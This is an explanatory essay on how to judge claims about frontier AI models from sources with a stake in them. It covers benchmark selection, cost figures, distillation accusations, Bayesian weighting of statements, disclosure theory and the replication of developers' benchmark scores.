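# Verifying claims about frontier AI models when every source has a stake

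## What is claimed about AI models, by whom, and what each party gains

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build such models, most of them in the United States and China, and developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors, regulators and rival governments act on claims about how capable a new model is, how cheaply its developer made it, and whether the developer borrowed from someone else. Most of these claims come from interested sources, meaning parties that gain or lose depending on whether others believe them. The developer is the most obvious one, but competitors, chip sellers, analysts with paying clients, governments, safety campaigners and professional sceptics also have stakes.

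*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that even developers who want to make verifiable claims may lack the means to do so, and proposed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms to help. Six years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, still listed developers' incentive to keep important information proprietary as an obstacle to managing AI risk.

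### How a model is made, released and tested

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths are numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, either with further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Analysts call the total computation "training compute" and count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training produces a file of these weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it or compare the file with another.

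Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art one. The student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, so a company that guards its weights can still end up supplying a competitor's training data.

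Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The developer can change the closed model or the filters around it without telling them.

People compare models by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish their own results, called self-reported scores, when they release a model. If the model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers (contamination), the score partly reflects memory. Some evaluators therefore keep held-out benchmarks, whose tasks developers never see. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and repeated turns, and on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance.

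### Capability, cost and independence

"This model can do AI research" is too vague to be true or false. To make the claim testable, the speaker has to specify the model version, the tasks, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Test conditions can affect a score more than the choice of model does. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from the older model, so the gap between evaluators was ten times the gap between models, though Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind raised one of its scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several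 attempts. Both figures can be accurate, because they measure different things. Claims about capability lag, the time between one group's model reaching a level of ability and another group's reaching it, therefore require testing both models under the same conditions.

A cost claim should specify whether it covers one training run, the whole research programme, or use of the finished model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became famous for a figure of under $6 million that covered only the official training run, as its own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, and puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. A truthful figure for the final runs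 can therefore understate a developer's research computing bill by a factor of four to ten, and that bill excludes salaries. These estimates are very uncertain and cover only three companies, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three. A model that is cheap to train can also cost more to use than its rivals. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found an American model that cost 35% less on average to reach a similar level of performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

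Independence is the hardest of the three to define, because it can refer to a model's weights, its data or its hardware. South Korea's government had to define it when it set up a contest to build a "sovereign" model and lent the teams scarce chips. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped one contestant, Naver Cloud. The ministry required teams to start from freshly initialised weights and form them through their own training, according to the briefing that Inven Global published as *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Naver had taken its video and audio encoders, the components that turn pictures and sound into something a language model can process, from an existing open model and left their weights frozen. Digital Today reported that fine-tuning a foreign model would not have satisfied the ministry either. A Naver representative countered, in The Asia Business Daily's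 *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, that the vision encoder was "a kind of tool" which the company could later swap for its own. The disagreement was over what "independent" means, since nobody disputed that Naver had borrowed the encoders, and the ministry promised more specific standards for the next round.

A model's provenance includes its starting weights, its training data and any teacher models. Even if a developer trained its own weights from scratch, its model may have gained much of its skill through distillation from a competitor's model. Hardware is also relevant because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Sun and Mackenzie (2025) report in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'* that American authorities opened an inquiry into whether DeepSeek had got around the restrictions by buying chips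 through Singapore. Establishing how DeepSeek got its chips would not establish where its weights or data came from.

### The parties and their stakes

Developers make the first and most frequent claims about AI models. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges people to read model releases as advertising to customers and investors, given the billions of dollars behind each one. The best evidence for that view is how developers select benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a programming test,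 but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one, and xAI switched from calling it "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. Even if every score in such an announcement is accurate, a customer still cannot compare two models side by side.

Competitors know the technology best and gain the most from a rival's embarrassment. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called DeepSeek's cost claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". A week earlier his parent company, Alphabet, had announced plans for $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, which is harder to defend if a frontier model costs $6 million. But Hassabis was right on his central point, that the figure seemed to cover only the final round of training, and anyone could confirm this in DeepSeek's own report. Eleven months later the head of the Korean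 startup Psionic AI wrongly alleged that Upstage, another team in the sovereign-model contest, had derived its model from a Chinese one. Upstage opened its full training record at a public session the next day, and the accuser apologised the day after, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Both accusers had something to gain, which was a good reason to check their claims but did not indicate whether the claims were true.

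Developers also accuse rivals of distillation. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, of widespread distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A developer in OpenAI's position benefits if people believe that rivals caught up by copying, because this protects its reputation and strengthens the case for restricting those rivals.

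Chip sellers gain when buyers think that good models need a lot of hardware and that every country should have its own. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis describes Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, as the largest supporter of sovereign AI. SemiAnalysis also has a stake, since it presents its analysis of such matters as "implications for investors". Unlike Nvidia, it doesn't always gain from the same conclusion. Its clients pay for views they can trade on, so it gains more from confident, surprising claims than from reporting that nobody can tell.

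Governments test AI models and also compete with each other through them. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results with the line "American AI dominates", and CAISI's mandate includes advancing American leadership in AI. Still, CAISI named the models and gave its main results as numbers, which critics can examine. Some benchmarks were private, which guards against contamination but prevents outsiders from repeating the full evaluation.

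A year later, several US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless and, in the same statement, defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. Chen and Li (2026) reported the reply in the state-run Global Times, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The Associated Press noted in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) that talks between the American and Chinese presidents were scheduled. South Korea's ministry judges a contest that it also funds and promotes. It withheld the teams' scores to avoid harming the companies, but reported that some teams had met or exceeded targets that the companies had set for themselves.

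Safety campaigners gain support, money and sometimes legislation when the public believes that models are powerful and dangerous. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that these groups are numerous, well funded and deserving of scepticism, but adds that many of the people promoting attacks on them are industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated. Sceptics have readerships and reputations to protect. Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* in his own newsletter, and a writer known for doubt loses some credibility whenever a reported leap turns out to be real. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, goes further and would "almost entirely discount" companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. This protects people against inflated claims,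 but it would also have them ignore a true warning until it was verified.

### Conflicting interests

Developers sometimes want their models to score low. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. When a framework requires costly safeguards once a model reaches a threshold of dangerous ability, a low score on a test of that ability, such as help with biological weapons, lets the developer avoid them. Stein-Perlman argued that companies fail to draw out their models' full abilities on these tests, for instance by withholding tools that a real user would have or by failing a model over the format of its answer. He also argued that companies did not justify their conclusions well. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 fell short of dangerous ability when the model had matched or beaten human experts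 on three of four biology tests. Haste could explain much of this just as well as self-interest could.

METR (2026) raised a similar objection to part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that the risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR judged that this part of the report did not adequately support the conclusion, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Developers do sometimes accept conclusions that are inconvenient for them. During 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

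Alarming claims are harder to interpret, because one statement can be both a warning and an advertisement. The title of Serazio (2026), *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this point, since a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. On November 30, 2026, a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption that protects much online banking. Before the research was published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation of frontier AI, and Anthropic's stock jumped. *AI: The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) describes this sequence as central to a New York Times essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. The jump in the stock price is equally consistent with a publicity stunt and with investors responding to what they took for a real advance.

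There is a decent case that the labs' warnings are sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the large labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so their staff are often warning about progress that others can't yet see. The same column describes labs in a panic over public hostility and senators of both parties alarmed by an Anthropic researcher who had quit and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". If the warnings were marketing, this reaction suggests they would be doing the labs serious harm.

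### What an outsider has to trust

Because motives are this tangled, it is usually more productive to ask how much of a party's evidence an outsider would have to take on trust. The table runs from the least trust required to the most.

| Evidence | Examples | What an outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable object | Downloadable weights, a computer-checked proof, a chip | That the object is the one the claim concerns |
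| A test under known conditions | A benchmark run with stated model version, scaffold and number of attempts | That the tester ran it as described and left out no awkward results |
| A record only one side holds | Account logs, training records, invoices | That the holder kept it honestly, interpreted it correctly and showed the relevant part |
| A bare statement | An executive's remark in an interview | The speaker |

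Even when outsiders can inspect a proof or a model's weights, they can verify only part of a claim. A computer-checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how much human help the model had in finding it. Downloadable weights let anyone look for parts borrowed from other models, but don't reveal what the training run cost. The Naver dispute began when people compared the weights of Naver's encoder with those of an Alibaba model and found them closely similar.

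Much of the argument over distillation rests on records that only one side holds. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that a campaign had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). The numbers are precise, but only Anthropic can count the accounts. A party can make such records more credible by opening them to inspection, as Upstage did, or by publishing them where false figures carry legal penalties. Denain and Wu could estimate the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had disclosed it to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Hassabis did neither when he said that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's model and added, "We just don't talk about it very much."

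How much assurance an outsider needs depends on whether they are worried about error or deceit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, each requiring deeper access. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months testing a system through the developer's interface, with limited internal information. At the highest, the auditor verifies continuously, with a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance. Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch intentional deception, which the two upper levels aim to address. The paper rates the lowest level as achievable now, with early pilots complete.

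## How much a statement from an interested party should count

Few claims about frontier models ever reach an auditor. Usually a reader has only a statement and a rough idea of what the speaker gains if people believe it. Bayes' rule turns the question of how far to change one's mind into a single multiplication:

> odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The economist Paul Milgrom built his theory of favourable and unfavourable evidence on this odds form of Bayes' rule. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and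 such a signal leaves every belief unchanged.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model beats its rivals at programming, and the developer then announces that it does. If developers make this announcement 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. The reader's odds rise from 0.43 to 0.68, which is equivalent to a rise in probability from 30% to 40%.

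Now suppose a developer admits that its model trails a rival, and the prior for that claim is again 30%. Developers whose models trail might admit it only 40% of the time, because they can keep quiet, but developers whose models don't trail would very rarely say they do, perhaps 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the probability that the model trails to about 90%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the results move a lot with them:

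| Statement | Made if true | Made if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting at 30% | Belief, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast that any developer would make | 95% | 95% | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Ordinary boast | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 40% | 8% |
| Boast from a developer that rarely overclaims | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 67% | 20% |
| Admission with a hidden benefit | 40% | 10% | 4 | 63% | 17% |
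| Admission with no benefit | 40% | 2% | 20 | 90% | 51% |

To weigh a developer's statement, the reader mostly needs to estimate how likely the developer would be to make it if it were false. The developer's record is the best guide, so a company whose past claims held up under testing deserves more belief than a newcomer with the same incentives.

### Statements against interest

DeepSeek's admission that it trails the leading American models seems to go against its interest, but whether such an admission does so depends on who is listening. A developer loses sales by telling customers its model is weak, but may avoid the cost of extra safeguards by telling a regulator the same thing. If a hidden benefit like this raises the rate of false admissions from 2% to 10%, the ratio falls from 20 to 4.

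Safety warnings are the hardest case. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival may respond by speeding up.

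In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose most from that response, so they stay silent more often. Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find a certain danger are advanced, and that 20% of the advanced laboratories publish the finding, compared with 30% of the others. Advanced laboratories then account for only half of the published warnings. A warning backed by proof still establishes that the danger exists, but it is weaker evidence of a technical lead than it would be if publication were compulsory. Ding also finds that rewarding laboratories for warnings can make rivals accelerate more often after each warning, even though the share of advanced laboratories among those issuing warnings stays the same. These results are theoretical, and according to the paper, public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

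### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff, whatever it says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information such statements can convey. In its model, a sender who knows the value of some quantity sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The sender prefers a somewhat higher action than the receiver does.

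In a simple case, the quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and its ideal action. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this setting to test the honesty of language models and gives the formulas. The sender cannot credibly report an exact number, because the receiver would expect exaggeration. It can credibly say which of several bands the number falls in, and each band must be wider than the one below it by four times the sender's bias. If b is the bias as a fraction of the scale, N bands are possible only when 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

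Suppose the sender has a bias of 10 points, meaning it wants the receiver to choose a number 10 points above the true value. Its messages can then distinguish only two bands on the 100-point scale, 0 to 30 and 30 to 100. The receiver responds to "low" with 15 and to "high" with 65, the midpoints. A sender whose true value is 30 wants the receiver to choose 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one message. Senders below 30 do better by saying "low" and senders above 30 by saying "high". With a bias of 2 points, there are five bands, of widths 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36. With a bias of 25 points or more, the receiver learns nothing from any message. The bands widen towards the top of the scale, so the receiver learns least from the most flattering messages.

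Crawford and Sobel proved in general that the sender communicates only which band the truth falls in and that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as their interests converge. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such bands exist and supplied a sound proof, so the theorem still holds.

Developers often have a stronger incentive to mislead than the sender in this model, who wants the receiver to be only slightly wrong. A company seeking customers would like people to think its model is as capable as possible, whatever the truth. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cheap talk then carries no information, because every sender picks whichever message produces the response they all prefer. Even when interests coincide, the receiver may ignore the sender, who then has no reason to send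 informative messages.

Real announcements are more informative than this because a company that misleads its customers can lose them, and regulators can punish false statements to investors. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* develops the theory for this case, in which a speaker can lie but is penalized for it. People also seem to be more honest than the theory requires. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as predicted, but consistently more than the model allows. This is only mild reassurance, because students playing for small sums may not be a good guide to how a company raising billions behaves.

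### What silence reveals

A statement from an interested party should count for more when the party can prove it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a doctor's class standing, which anyone can check, with the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A model's score on a named benchmark with stated conditions is like the class standing, and "Our most capable model yet" is like the boast.

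In Grossman's example, a seller of apples knows how many are in each box and may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold any fact about a product but cannot misreport one. Buyers assume he withholds only bad news, so he does best by disclosing everything.

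Suppose a developer's model has scored 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 on a test, each equally likely, and the developer wants people to think the score is high. If readers took silence to mean an average score of 70, developers with 80 or 90 would publish. Readers would then take silence to mean an average of 60, so a developer with 70 would publish too. That would lower the average to 55, so a developer with 60 would also publish. Only a developer with 50 would have nothing to gain by publishing.

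If a developer would boast 95% of the time when its model leads and 60% of the time when it does not, its silence is far stronger evidence than a boast would be. The developer would stay quiet 5% of the time when its model leads and 40% of the time when it does not, so silence has a likelihood ratio of one eighth and lowers the probability that the model leads from 30% to 5%.

Unravelling depends on three assumptions that often fail for AI developers:

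- Disclosure is free. If publishing costs the equivalent of 12 points in the example above, because it takes staff time or helps competitors, developers with 80 and 90 still publish but the others do not, and silence indicates an average of 60.
- The audience knows that the developer has the information. If there is an even chance that it never ran the test, silence indicates about 66, and a developer with 50 or 60 can hide among those that have no score.
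- The developer has no innocent reason for secrecy. A company may withhold sample questions from a biological-weapons test because they would help an attacker.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that one equation covers the first two failures. Let x be the value of the hidden information and c the private cost of revealing it. The value P that an audience assigns to silence must equal the average x among parties for whom x − c is less than P, meaning those who would rather stay silent. For a party with no evidence, c is infinite. A security risk also counts as a cost, one that doesn't depend on how good the result is. The paper also shows that when very bad outcomes are common enough, everyone may disclose despite the cost, because audiences would judge silence so harshly. This corrects a common overstatement in the field, that any cost of disclosure leads to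 concealment. In a sample of company earnings forecasts, managers volunteered a good deal of bad news, which the simpler models rule out.

How much a missing result should count depends on why it might be missing. Developers choose very different sets of benchmarks, so the absence of any particular one means little. It means more if the developer reported that benchmark for three models in a row but not for the fourth, since it has almost certainly run the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers vary considerably in how they report tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It suggests that they may leave out example questions because of security concerns, but points out that they could supply some other missing details, such as the number of questions, by summarising the benchmark's original paper. Security concerns therefore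 don't explain why those details are missing, though carelessness might.

In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), parties pay to certify the age of fresh observations and stay quiet about the age of stale ones, so an undated test result is probably old.

People often aren't suspicious enough when an interested party leaves information out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders published favourable information and hid unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was hidden unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI announcements seldom get that feedback, because they rarely learn which scores the developer left out.

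### The best of ten results

A developer can publish a true result and still mislead by hiding how many others it had to choose from. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a general reason why an audience's suspicion of silence can fail to force full disclosure ("unravelling"). The audience doesn't know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender cannot prove that it has no more.

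The size of the distortion is easy to calculate if each result equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise. For example, if a model's true score is 70% on each of several 200-question tests of the same skill, chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points.

| Results to choose from | Average overstatement of the best, in standard deviations | Average best score when the truth is 70% |
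|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.0% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 76.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 78.1% |

A five-point difference is enough to reorder a ranking of closely matched models. Selective publication also weakens the evidence a result provides. Suppose a model passes a test half the time if it really is better than its rival and 5% of the time if it isn't. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a 30% belief that the model is better to 81%. If the developer ran ten independent tests like this and published a success, the reader has learned only that the model passed at least one of the ten. That is almost certain if the model is better, but it also happens 40% of the time if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio drops to 2.5 and the belief rises to only 52%.

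A reader who knows how many tests a developer ran can correct for selective reporting. Milgrom analyses a salesman who can show only a few of his many facts and picks the most favourable. A sensible buyer assumes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts there are, while readers of an AI model announcement usually don't know how many tests the developer ran. Developers could remove this doubt by committing to a list of tests in advance. The 2025 comparison of chemical and biological reporting recommends a version of this, in which developers publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk.

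*GardenBench* (2026) notes that model providers often publish their evaluations selectively and that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on some benchmarks. Selective publication would produce that gap, but so would outside researchers using a weaker scaffold or putting less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

Selecting the best result can exaggerate it even when nobody intends to mislead. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. Milgrom describes the same effect in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overvalued the prize. If ten equally good laboratories each publish one honest result and journalists write about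 the highest, the headline overstates that laboratory's ability by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

### Repeated reports and opposed sources

When several people make the same claim, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios only if their statements are independent given whether the claim is true. Five independent boasts with a ratio of 1.6 each would have a combined ratio of about 10 and raise belief from 30% to 81%. But if four of the five are news articles repeating the developer's announcement, and the journalists would have written them whether the claim was true or false, each article has a ratio of 1. Belief should then rise only to about 40%, as it would from the announcement alone.

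An article adds evidence for a claim only to the extent that its author checked something and would have written differently if the check had failed. For example, the DeepSeek training cost given in many articles came from one technical report.

A reader should ask where each party got its information before counting how many parties agree, even when the parties are authoritative. For example, American agencies and American developers have both accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. If the agencies relied on the developers' account logs, the two accusations amount to one piece of evidence. They are worth considerably more together if the agencies had intelligence of their own.

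Agreement is most informative when the parties want opposite conclusions. A developer might claim a lead, with the usual likelihood ratio of 1.6, and its closest competitor might concede it. If the competitor would concede 30% of the time when the claim is true and 3% when it is false, the concession has a ratio of 10. Together the two statements raise the probability that the claim is true from 30% to 87%, mostly because of the concession. DeepSeek and its critic Hassabis agreed about what the company's cost figure covered, despite their opposing interests.

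Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may lead even a naive and poorly informed decision-maker to the right conclusion, if the parties can supply verifiable information and their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Without sufficient opposition, competition generally isn't enough to protect an unsophisticated audience.

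Parties that oppose each other may still want the same thing on a particular question. A safety campaigner and a developer may fight over regulation, but both can gain when the public believes that a model is dangerously capable, so their agreement about its power deserves less weight than it would if their interests were opposed on that question. An American laboratory and a Chinese one may both want people to believe that AI is advancing quickly, but their interests diverge on whether a specific Chinese model has caught up.

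### Is it a fallacy to discount by motive?

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy. A developer could object that considering its stake in a claim commits this fallacy, since the company's share price doesn't affect whether its model beats its rivals.

A speaker's motive does not make a claim less likely to be true, but it does affect how often the speaker would make the claim if it were false, and so how much the statement should count as evidence. If a company would announce a breakthrough regardless of the facts, its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader who thought the claim 30% likely beforehand should still think it 30% likely. Lowering that estimate to 10% because the company has an interest would be a fallacy unless the company were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true, which is rare. Newport's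 proposal to "almost entirely discount" companies' unverified claims therefore avoids the fallacy if discounting means keeping one's earlier estimate rather than assuming the opposite.

A better version of the objection is that the method is too flexible. Almost everyone has a stake in AI, so a reader who dislikes a conclusion can point to its source's stake and choose a rate of false statements high enough to dismiss it. Writing down likelihoods doesn't prevent this bias, but it makes the guess visible, so someone else can dispute the 60% or ask whether the reader would use the same figure for a company they admire.

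## Repeating a developer's own results

Outsiders can repeat developers' work to learn how often published scores are wrong, and so how much weight to give them. They can check a score by rerunning the same benchmark on the released model, which may take only hours. They can also check the developer's explanation of where an ability came from by training a new model with the published method. Doing this in full can cost as much as the original project, so people usually attempt it on a much smaller scale.

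### How often the scores hold up

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error |
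|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 (from a third party, endorsed by Mistral) | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch's is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The comparison is good evidence that these developers didn't invent their scores, but it could easily miss slight inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a gap has to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and on average the seven are 1.1 points higher, which could be due to chance or a slightly favourable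 choice of settings.

The test is also more lenient than it looks. Epoch's standard errors are about what 198 randomly drawn questions would produce. For a model that scores 72%, that is √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 198), or 3.2 points. Most of that uncertainty is about how the model would do on other questions. Because Epoch and the developers used the same questions, much of it should cancel out when their scores are compared.

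One benchmark and one model per developer is a small sample, and choosing a different model would have revealed a discrepancy. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't tell which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and sampling settings.

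### One evaluation, step by step

A ten-point gap can arise without dishonesty, because an evaluator makes many choices that can affect the score. Epoch AI has described these choices in order.

The evaluator begins with a prompt and a few sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Four widely used sets of evaluation code use different wording for the GPQA prompt and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the wording and temperature on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. The prompt therefore hardly matters for a modern model on a simple quiz.

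The scaffold matters far more once a model has to act. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives one of 500 real bug reports from Python projects and edits the code, and software tests decide whether the fix works. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) describes a larger gap for an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported 57.6% using a scaffold called Agentless, while Epoch measured 33% with its own tools, which some models often failed to operate.

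The computer the model works on has a smaller effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model, with one scaffold, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous set-up than with the strictest. Some tasks crashed under strict limits, while generous ones let the model install large software packages that otherwise wouldn't fit in memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for its version 4.0.

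Scoring can go wrong even on multiple-choice questions. Epoch gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get 25%. Other benchmarks use a second model to grade answers, and the choice of grader affects the result.

The result may also depend on the interface the evaluator uses to reach the model. MiniMax (2025) reported that its M2 model scored 87 on Tau², a test of tool use, when the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, and 64 when it didn't. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which many evaluators use for every model, does not pass reasoning back. An outsider with standard tools could therefore have measured M2 at 23 points below its best without noticing anything wrong. MiniMax has a commercial reason to make this point, since it recommends its own service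 as the remedy, but anyone can test the explanation by running the model both ways.

Evaluators of open-weight models often rent access from a company that hosts them, and Epoch found that these hosts were the largest source of error. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests when busy. One ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort whatever level Epoch requested. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving newer models than established ones, which matters because people most want independent scores just after a release.

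Finally, results can differ by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on a single run per task varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the evaluator gets.

### What a failed replication shows

Most of these faults lower scores, since a truncated answer or a broken tool counts as a failure. A lower score on a rerun is therefore weak evidence against the developer's claim until the evaluator has shown that the set-up works.

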